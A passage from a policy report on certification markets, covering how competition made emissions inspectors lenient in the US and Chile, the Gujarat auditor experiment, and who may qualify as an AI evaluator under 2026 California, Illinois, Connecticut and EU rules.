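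New stations reacted most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the effect on an established station. New stations with no rival nearby were almost one percentage point stricter than established ones, so they were not inherently lax. They needed customers but could not offer a discount because the state fixed the price. Forty per cent of them closed within a year.

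The study cannot prove that competition caused the leniency, because owners decide where to open stations and mechanics may learn tricks from nearby garages. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Competition is the most likely explanation given the comparisons, but the size of its effect is less certain.

### When a monopoly ends in Chile

Chile offers a better test because its transport ministry decides how many inspection firms may operate in each area. The ministry awards the right to operate through public tenders, which also set the price. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies 13 markets where the ministry let in more firms. Using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, it compares results for the same vehicle and the same firm before and after the new competitor arrived.

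After a competitor entered, vehicles became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the full inspection at the existing firm. The pass rate on emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90 per cent, so existing firms rejected about half as many polluting vehicles as before. The effect was strongest where the existing firm had been the only one in the market, and further competitors added little to it.

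This could explain why the American estimates are so small. In California, sharing a nine-digit postcode with a competitor raised a station's pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points. Drivers in California and New York already had many stations to choose from, so one more made little difference. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many stations, and found almost no effect, despite other signs of cheating there.

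Chilean stations are not allowed to repair cars or sell parts, so they lacked the conflict of interest that the EPA had blamed for leniency in American garages. They still became lenient once drivers could go elsewhere. The EPA may have been right to prefer central contractors, but for a reason it did not emphasise. A contractor with a region to itself loses no business by failing a car, because the driver has nowhere else to go. A ban on repairs would do much less to prevent leniency if several test-only firms competed for the same drivers.

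Some of the Chilean evidence is open to question. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. The authors think firms were building a reputation for easy passes, since they knew about the entry a year ahead, but something else may also have been changing in those markets. Air pollution near monitoring stations rose by about 20 per cent after entry, but the ministry mainly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, which could have raised pollution on its own. The comparison of pass rates is more reliable because it follows individual vehicles.

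Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to a single operator, chosen by competitive tender, as Spain, Portugal and Ireland already do in some form. Firms would still compete for the contract but could not compete for drivers by being lenient. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and charge those who want to switch.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers and the state's pollution regulator tried to make these audits more honest by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

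The auditors already had to meet detailed eligibility criteria. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

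These rules did not produce honest audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but when independent teams measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent of the readings were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the independent teams' readings.

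The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
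| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of in advance | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They visited without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

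Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked plants in the old system without warning the auditors, and found that auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors in it still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit.

Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants in the new one, which could no longer hire or dismiss them. The new system used auditors the state had already certified, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better ones, and stricter degree requirements could hardly have produced it.

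About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely cut off power to a plant that was slightly over the limit but often did so when readings were more than ten times the limit, so truthful reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up.

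The researchers introduced assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy began a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonus started, which suggests that it helped, but every auditor in that system became eligible at once, so this was not a randomised comparison.

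Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them. With re-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. If the researchers had assigned auditors but let plants pay them, a plant could have bargained the fee down until the auditor could not afford to take measurements. The reasoning is sensible, and a government that adopts only one or two of the parts cannot assume it will get the same results.

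The fall in pollution is also less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimated fall, which drops from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. Two years may have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

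### Car approval in Europe before and after Volkswagen

A European car maker could choose both its regulator and its tester, whereas Gujarat's plants could choose only their auditor. A national authority has to approve a new model before the maker can sell it in the EU, and the approval is valid in every member state. Under the rules in force at the time of the Volkswagen scandal, a maker could apply to any member state's authority. The authority relied on testing organisations it had designated, called technical services, and the maker chose and paid one of them. Some tests took place in the maker's own laboratory. Like a manufacturer of medical devices, a car maker could therefore shop around at two stages.

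In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Authorities in Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom had approved the group's cars, and in December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against all four for failing to penalise the company.

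Volkswagen's use of four authorities does not prove that it was looking for a lenient one. Even an honest technical service following the official procedure would have passed the cars, because engineers had written the software to defeat that procedure. As at PIP, the rules on what testers had to check were part of the problem. But a technical service that depended on car makers for its income had little reason to run an unofficial road test, and an authority that became more demanding could lose applications to another country.

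EU legislators replaced the system with Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now check at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the country the year before. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year would have to make at least 70 checks. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also reviews how national authorities approve vehicles and supervise technical services.

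Car makers can still choose the authority and the technical service. In 2016 the Commission proposed ending direct payments from makers to technical services, but legislators left that out of the final Regulation. Europe therefore adopted something like Gujarat's re-checks without the random assignment or central payment. The re-checks may work better on their own in Europe than they would have in Gujarat, because the fines fall on the car maker, and a lenient test is worth less to a company that could later be fined €30,000 per car.

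### When more testers help

The emissions studies support a narrow conclusion, that adding testers makes testing worse when the tested party chooses the tester, wants above all to pass, and can find a more lenient one. New York and Chile met all three conditions, and their governments had also fixed the price, so stations had few ways to attract customers other than leniency. The decline in credit rating quality that some researchers found as Fitch grew fits this pattern.

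In a theoretical paper, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that even a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising. Inspection stations have little room to specialise because they all sell the same test. AI evaluators have more, for instance in biological risks or cyberattacks, and an insurer or government customer might prefer a strict evaluator. But a frontier developer that only wants to satisfy a legal requirement would look for a lenient evaluator, as drivers look for lenient stations. The developer would also have more influence than a driver, because losing one client would hurt an evaluator with five possible clients much more than losing one driver hurts a garage.

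Chile's proposed solution, a single operator for each area, would work poorly for AI evaluation. Car inspectors follow a standard procedure, so little is lost if only one firm carries it out. AI evaluators still disagree about what to test and how, and a single evaluator could miss the same problems for years without anyone noticing.

Gujarat shows that a regulator can keep many testers without letting them compete on leniency. In the experiment's second year, 34 certified audit firms were working there, and the plants in the new system could not choose among them. An AI law could likewise admit any competent evaluator and have someone other than the developer assign the work, perhaps with money from a pooled fund. Re-checks would be harder to copy. A chimney's dust emissions can be measured, so a second team can show that the first was wrong. But two competent evaluators could examine the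 same model and disagree in good faith about whether it is dangerous, so a regulator that paid them for accuracy would first need proficiency tests.

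## Who may evaluate AI systems under current laws and bills

The researchers in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the factories. The AI laws that California, Illinois and Connecticut passed in 2026 let developers choose any evaluator that meets the eligibility criteria, so a developer can hire a lenient evaluator if it meets them.

Earlier state laws set no such limits. California and New York already required the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm note, points out that each company describes its own policy and that neither state requires an audit.

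CIO Dive reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills in September 2026. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. The Illinois Act, which began as SB 315, requires annual audits. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222, sets up a pilot programme for IVOs.

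| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on eligibility | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Auditors register with the same agency | The developer, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general | Department of Consumer Protection, by approval |
| Competence test | Can assess AI risks; has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Team must have the necessary skills between them | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts | Applicant describes its methods and its staff's qualifications |
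| Independence test | Manages conflicts; does not depend on the company for operations or management | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing of its own work | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Applicant submits its own policy |
| Who pays | The company may, at "reasonable market rates" and regardless of the result | The company may pay reasonable compensation | The developer may, regardless of the result | No rule |
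| Cap on evaluators | None | None | None | Five |
| Effect on liability | Following an identified audit standard is relevant but not conclusive | None stated | None stated | Evidence in some private injury and damage cases |
| Is evaluation mandatory? | No | No | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | No |
| Start date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 | 1 October 2027, ending 31 March 2031 |

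### California's designation criteria

SB 813 requires the agency to consider four things about an applicant: its ability to assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the company. It does not specify how much expertise is "sufficient". The agency could ask for a professional licence, a university degree or a good score on a proficiency test, and each choice would admit different applicants.

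The agency must also align its criteria with existing professional and regulatory audit standards as far as practicable. It must consider published work by AI auditors, developers and independent experts, but the law does not require it to align with that work. Accountants wrote many of the existing audit standards, so alignment favours firms that already follow them. The standards are useful for tasks such as record-keeping and reviewing a colleague's conclusions, and a common format would let buyers compare reports. But they offer little help in judging whether an evaluator can detect that a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

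SB 813's definitions could further narrow who qualifies as an evaluator. An IVO is a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor is someone who conducts a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditing firms routinely do such assessments, but a laboratory that measures how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon may never do one.

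Under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to "register" with the agency. Legislators may have wanted to protect specialist laboratories, but IVOs under SB 813 are designated rather than registered, and the definition still describes them as auditors of compliance. The agency will have to reconcile the two provisions. It will also have to decide what counts as assessing a system "in operation", since much of the most valuable testing takes place before a model's release.

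SB 813 explicitly allows universities and nonprofits to be AI auditors, which helps applicants that a narrower definition might have excluded. The bill also lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule is less useful because the market is too new to have a usual rate. Suppose a developer pays $5 million for an evaluation that costs $2 million to carry out. The evaluator would have a strong reason to keep the client happy, and if only three firms sold the service, the agency would struggle to show that $5 million was above the market rate. The ban on tying payment to results would not help either, because the developer could hire another evaluator the following year.

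SB 813's independence test could be harder for a nonprofit to pass than for a large consultancy. An IVO may have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. METR, a nonprofit, relies on developers for access to their models, and if the agency treats that as operational dependence, it will exclude almost everyone who tests unreleased models. A consultancy that earns $50 million a year from a developer for unrelated work might pass, because the bill does not ban such business. The test is whether the applicant identifies and manages its conflicts, and whether its financial relationships affect its judgement. To treat the two applicants evenly, the agency would have to define dependence by how much an evaluator would lose if the developer ended the relationship.

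The law guarantees developers a part in settling these questions. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consult consumer groups, academics, auditors and others "as appropriate", but the law does not reserve places for them in the working groups. Engineers know how the systems work, and competitors might object if one company tried to write its own practices into the criteria. They have less reason to object on questions where all developers have the same interest, such as how much an evaluator may publish.

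Even so, the rewards for controlling California's list may be modest. No company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. On a literal reading, this clause does not require the auditor to be a designated IVO, so a developer could get the same benefit in court by hiring an auditor the agency had never approved, as long as it followed the right standard. If that reading holds, firms would gain more from influencing the audit standard than from keeping rivals off the list.

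The law also lacks two protections found in credit rating rules: a deadline for deciding on applications and a duty to disclose performance statistics. IVOs will have to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on how often they found a problem or missed one. The agency could still ask for such figures in its criteria.

### Registration and the accountants' exemption

Under California's other law, AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit from January 2029 without registering. In practice almost any firm can register, even one with three people, because the agency does not have to test applicants before giving them a number and the fee may not exceed what the scheme costs to run. Applicants must supply their contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and their operating procedure, including the basis for any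 claim that their methods are accurate.

AB 1405's more demanding rules apply once an auditor starts work. The auditor may not audit anything it designed or operated for the client, or assign someone who had an important role at the client in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year. Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 bars an audit outright if the auditor has a relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The bill leaves the agency to decide which relationships meet that standard.

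AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules by deeming them to satisfy its standards of independence, objectivity and integrity. The same list of standards requires an audit team to have the knowledge and specialised expertise for the job, so an accounting firm that follows its professional code also counts as having enough expertise in AI.

The list even includes any further professional standards that the agency may adopt. If the agency decided in 2030 that every audit team must pass a proficiency test on AI systems with known faults, a specialist laboratory would have to take the test, but an accounting firm could argue that the law already deems it compliant. The agency might then need the legislature to change the law.

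Accountants would also answer to a different authority. If the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the rules, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors itself and remove those auditors from the register.

There is a reasonable case for exempting accountants from AB 1405's independence rules. They already have detailed independence rules of their own, and the Board can revoke their licences. In some respects those rules are stricter than AB 1405, so making accountants comply with both would add paperwork without making them more independent. The case for exempting them from the technical expertise rule is weaker, because the accountants' code requires professional competence but wasn't designed to determine whether a team can examine a frontier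 model. California could have exempted accountants from the independence rules and kept the expertise rule for everyone.

### The Illinois mandate

Of these laws, only Illinois's guarantees evaluators any work. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state Senate approved the wording in May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the Senate's rules on auditors became law.

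The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Illinois does not require the auditor to test the model, so a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly and receive a good report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, for instance whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

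Accounting firms and compliance consultancies know how to do much of this work. They would need more help with a framework in which a company promised to withhold a model once it could give expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. An auditor could confirm from meeting records that the company ran its tests and approved the release, but would need to understand the tests to tell whether they would have detected that ability.

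Illinois tries to cover both kinds of work with its competence test. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's records requires "experience employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a specialist laboratory as a subcontractor. The law does not specify how much experience the firm needs, or whether the specialists must take part in the audit itself. A firm that once employed two safety researchers could claim to qualify, and a developer that wanted an easy audit might accept the claim.

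If five leading safety researchers founded a new company, they would have the expertise, but the company might have no record of employing anyone. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over this technicality, since the founders could sign employment contracts with their own firm. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" would be a bigger obstacle, because the founders might never have worked under them.

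Latham & Watkins expects these requirements to leave developers with few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The firm suggests that developers also consider companies that audit cybersecurity or data controls and could learn about frontier models before 2028. This is practical advice, but it means developers will help decide which firms gain the relevant experience.

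The Act does not define "financial interest" either. A developer that owned shares in its auditor would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models would count. If both do, the rule could exclude some consultancies and nonprofits. The Act does not require developers to change auditors after a few years, although EU law requires such a change for lead auditors of medical device factories.

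A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to fall under the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor. The attorney general will receive a redacted report that must include the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods, unless the developer has grounds to redact them. That should be enough to identify an obviously unsuitable auditor after the audit.

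### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

In Connecticut, an applicant to become an IVO must say which harms it will address, what level of risk it considers acceptable, how it will measure that risk and what result a model has to achieve. For example, an applicant might offer to verify that a customer service chatbot reveals personal data in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. It would have to explain how it arrived at that target and how it would keep checking after the model changed.

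This approach favours applicants that know how to measure a particular harm. A university laboratory could submit a better plan than a famous consultancy and would not need years of audit experience. Applicants also have to explain how their methods fit with guidance from organisations such as ISO "where appropriate", a milder requirement than California's alignment clause. An IVO could, however, choose a target that almost every model already meets. To prevent this, the Department of Consumer Protection will need staff who can judge the proposals. Its budget for the pilot is whatever money it has available. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) shows that the same bill also gives the department work on baby food, event tickets and mold removal.

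The department may approve at most five IVOs, and the law does not specify how to choose among applicants if more than five qualify. The department could take the first five to apply, the five largest or the five whose plans cover the widest range of risks. Taking the first five would favour organisations that already follow AI legislation closely and have applications ready in October 2027.

Independence is the least developed part of the law. An IVO must be an "independent third-party entity", but the law does not define the phrase or restrict who may pay the IVO. Each applicant proposes its own conflict-of-interest policy. The department might approve both a nonprofit that promises to take no money from the companies it verifies and a consultancy that promises only to disclose its other contracts.

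Connecticut has one strong safeguard that California and Illinois lack. The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The safeguard may work slowly, because serious harm could be rare and its cause hard to establish.

Verification by an independent verification organization (IVO) gives a developer a limited benefit in court. The developer can present the verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the IVO was approved to assess. It cannot use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make corrections the IVO required. These conditions give developers some reason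 to be honest with an IVO, but the benefit may be too small to persuade them to hire one.

The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it starts. By then it may know how many companies took part but have little evidence on whether verified models were safer. The department must also recommend reciprocity laws with other states where that would help, so an evaluator that won one of the first five places might be able to use its approval in those states.

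Virginia has not set any criteria yet. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes IVOs, reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and HB 797, which direct the state's Technology and Science Commission to study IVOs. The commission will probably look at what California and Connecticut have done, since there are few other examples.

### Licensing proposals in the states and Congress

Ohio and Minnesota have bills that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Ohio's licence would be voluntary, so a wrongly rejected laboratory would lose status and probably some customers, but it could keep building a record and apply again, whereas under a compulsory licence it would lose the whole market.

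If every state relied on the federal licence proposed in the FRONTIER AI Act, evaluators could not shop for a lenient state. But a badly written criterion would exclude a good evaluator from the whole country, and no state would have evidence from a different approach. The SEC's old recognition test for rating agencies had the same problem.

Illinois will also let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal rules meet several conditions, including a requirement for independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. Developers could rely on the FRONTIER AI Act or the draft Great American AI Act only if it met that requirement. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review would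 not qualify, but the firm thinks a later federal framework with audits and incident reports could.

### Whether California could define competence for Illinois

Illinois requires competent auditors but does not say who decides whether they are competent. California is writing criteria for competent evaluators, though it does not require anyone to hire them. No provision links the two laws, but California's criteria could become the working definition of competence in Illinois. This prediction is an inference about how companies and their lawyers are likely to behave.

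California's criteria for AI auditors could influence which auditors developers choose under Illinois law, even if Illinois officials don't adopt them. In 2028, for example, a developer might be choosing between an auditor that California has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and another that may be just as good but has no official status. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence". If the Illinois attorney general questioned the choice, the developer could defend the first auditor by citing California's finding. To defend the second, it would have to explain the auditor's technical record, perhaps to a judge who knows little about AI, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the first.

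The wider legal position makes this more likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's note, argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. The note covers developers' duties rather than auditors' qualifications, but a similar incentive applies, because a developer would rather pay for one audit that is useful in several states than hire a different auditor for each.

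There are also good reasons to doubt that California designation would qualify an auditor in Illinois. The Illinois legislature wrote a procedure for recognising federal rules and did not extend it to other states' rules. Illinois is also stricter about financial interests. An evaluator with a small shareholding in a developer might persuade California's agency that it manages the conflict, but it could not audit that developer in Illinois. California designation would therefore help to prove an auditor's competence but would be much weaker evidence of its independence.

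California's criteria are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins. The agency must then receive and decide on applications, so some developers will probably hire their first Illinois auditors before California has designated anyone. Under SB 813, the agency must consider the standards and best practices of AI auditors, and in early 2028 the auditors with the most relevant practice will be those the developers have already chosen. If California gives much weight to that experience, the developers will have helped set the criteria by choosing those auditors.

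Illinois could avoid relying on another state by naming its own accreditor. Its emergency management agency, which administers most of the Act, must publish an annual report starting in January 2029 and can recommend changes to the law. By then developers may have gone through a year of audits, and several auditors may have a reason to defend the existing arrangement.

### Product certifiers under the EU AI Act

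The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, relies on notified bodies to check some high-risk AI systems. As with medical devices, national authorities designate these bodies, and companies can choose which one to use.

Notified bodies have a smaller role in the Act than in medical device law. Companies that make AI for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions can assess their own systems. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body if they have not fully applied the official European standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which may involve a notified body. The European Commission, rather than notified bodies, supervises general-purpose models, including frontier models, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

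A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. It must not help design or sell the systems, or provide consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and enough permanent staff who know about the relevant kinds of AI system and data. The consultancy rule is clearer than anything in the California, Illinois or Connecticut laws, and it would be a serious obstacle for a firm that sells AI advice to the companies it hopes to certify.

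The Act sets no minimum number of staff or years of experience. Medical device law requires four years of experience for product file reviewers, and a similar rule for AI would exclude many capable people because the field is so young. The Act's vaguer test leaves room for them, but it also lets some national authorities be stricter than others. Official European standards may eventually fill in the details, because a certifier that meets the relevant standard can be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The standards committees would then write much of the eligibility test.

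The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes it easier for existing product certifiers to qualify as AI evaluators. A notified body that already certifies products such as medical devices or lifts can also check the AI in them. The authority must first confirm that the body meets four of the Act's requirements, which concern independence, consultancy, professional competence and staff. If the body applies for full designation under the Act, it can reuse documents from its earlier designation.

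This is convenient for manufacturers. A company that makes a scanner with an AI component would not want separate certifiers for the scanner and the software, and the product certifier knows how the scanner can hurt a patient. But it gives large testing companies such as TÜV Rheinland a considerable advantage over a new AI laboratory, which would have to learn product regulation and apply from the beginning. The result depends on how strictly authorities check the certifiers' staff. If they accept a few short training courses, existing certifiers could get an AI role before they are able to do the work.

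The designation rules have applied since August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Authorities therefore have more time to designate notified bodies before companies need them, which could prevent a repeat of the shortage in medical devices.

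The delay is harder on newcomers than on established testing companies, which can wait until 2028 because they earn money from certifying other products. A new AI testing laboratory that hires engineers, buys insurance and prepares its application in 2026 might have to cover those expenses for another year or more without any customers who are legally required to be assessed. A measure meant to relieve AI companies could therefore reduce the number of independent specialists available to assess them.

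### The international standard for AI certifiers

Regulators who want existing criteria could use ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, published in July 2025. Those certifiers check organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they assign responsibility, assess risks and review their use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general standard for management system certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know.

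Companies that already certify information security or quality management have the clearest advantage, since they know the general standard and may be accredited under it. They would need to add AI expertise to their existing system. A laboratory that tests models would have to build a certification business, and the standard does not primarily measure skill at testing models.

ISO/IEC 42006 could come into use in the US without any legislature adopting it. California's agency must consider standards from international organisations when it writes the IVO criteria, and AB 1405 calls for auditors to list the ISO standards they apply. An official who wants a recognised, easily checked credential might accept accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 as proof of competence.

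Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would be a sensible test for some of the work in Illinois, such as checking whether a developer reviews its safety framework every year and makes someone responsible for it. It would be a poor test for evaluators who examine models. Suppose a developer has a careful procedure for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, always follows it and keeps excellent records, but its tests are far too easy. An auditor of its management system could find every step in order. Someone would have to run harder tests on the model to discover the problem, and the accreditation does not show that a certifier can do that.

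## Who shaped the AI eligibility rules, and what they wanted

Several trade groups wanted California to rely on international standards like these instead of writing its own criteria for AI evaluators. They did not succeed, but SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. CalMatters has published the bill's drafts, committee analyses, and the positions of about two dozen organisations, so we can compare what each group wanted with what legislators wrote.

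If a lobbyist asks for a clause and it appears in the next draft, the lobbyist may have caused the change, or legislators may have wanted it anyway. By a standard like Carpenter and Moss's, capture is documented only if there is evidence of who sought a change and that legislators made it because of that request, and there are grounds to think the public lost by it. Capture is plausible if the text changed in an interested group's favor and nobody recorded why. It is unsupported if the group's role is only a guess.

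| Draft of SB 813 | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Effect on entry | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Anyone may apply, but few could qualify | Applicants audit their own independence |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Little change | Attorney General must write conflict-of-interest rules |
| January 2026 | Eight-member commission | Nonprofits and academic groups may explicitly apply | Commissioners may not work for AI companies or own their shares |
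| June 2026 | Seven-member commission | IVOs become a higher tier of AI auditor | AI companies get two seats |
| July 2026 | Seven-member commission | Criteria must align with existing audit standards where practicable | A practising accountant replaces the accountancy regulator |
| 24 August 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The higher tier disappears | IVOs may not depend financially on a company they assess |
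| 26 August 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Audits now concern a company's internal controls | IVOs may accept market-rate fees from that company |

### Fathom's plan for private regulators

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for private AI regulators called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). An applicant would send the state's Attorney General a plan for certifying AI products, which the Attorney General could accept or reject but not change. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence in court unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

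Fathom, the advocacy group that promotes IVOs, sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes a bill or leads the campaign for it. An April 2025 analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, which CalMatters reproduces, called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". The bill would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. A coalition of civil society groups doubted whether anyone in the country except Fathom could meet the requirements.

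The legal defence would have made a place on that short list very valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in injury claims, and a certificate would defeat 80 per cent of them. The developer would gain from paying up to $40 million a year for the certificate, even if the assessment cost only $2 million. It would also want the most lenient MRO it could find. The committee's staff similarly warned that MROs competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards.

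In response to the committee's objections, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a weaker one, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. He also agreed that the Attorney General should write conflict-of-interest rules and make MROs report on their directors and donors. Another committee held the bill back in May 2025, and when the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the liability protection.

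The record therefore shows that a would-be certifier promoted a law that would have created demand for its own services. It does not show capture, because that version never became law. Fathom may also have sincerely believed that private experts could keep up with AI better than a government agency could. Outside evaluation had other supporters too. It was one of the main recommendations of an AI panel appointed by the governor, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

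Some of the bill's opponents had a financial interest too. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already decide whether a company had been careful. The argument is reasonable, but a law that blocked injury claims would also have cost those lawyers business.

Several states use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO), and Fathom's promotion of the model is a likely source of the shared wording. California's SB 813 adopted the term in January 2026 in place of "multistakeholder regulatory organization", while Fathom was still the bill's sponsor. Fathom later wrote that the IVO model could "create a de facto national standard in the absence of federal action". However, California's records cannot show who drafted the bills in Ohio or Connecticut.

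### Seats for AI companies

The January 2026 draft let a new state commission choose the evaluators and set strict rules to keep the AI industry off the commission. Commissioners could not work for a company that developed or deployed AI, or own shares in an AI company except through a fund. After leaving, they would have to wait a year before taking a job with an IVO.

In June the bill reserved two of the commission's seven seats for AI businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. Legislators had to drop the employment ban for those two members, but they also dropped it for the other five, along with the ban on owning shares and the one-year wait. The industry could have been represented without these further changes.

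The new seats fit complaints that trade groups had made a year earlier. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the exclusion of industry from MROs, the private regulators in the first draft, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, had worried that industry views "may be underrepresented". These complaints may plausibly have led to the seats, although they were about MROs, and both groups still opposed the bill after June. Two members out of seven could not have outvoted the rest, though they might have influenced colleagues who knew less about AI.

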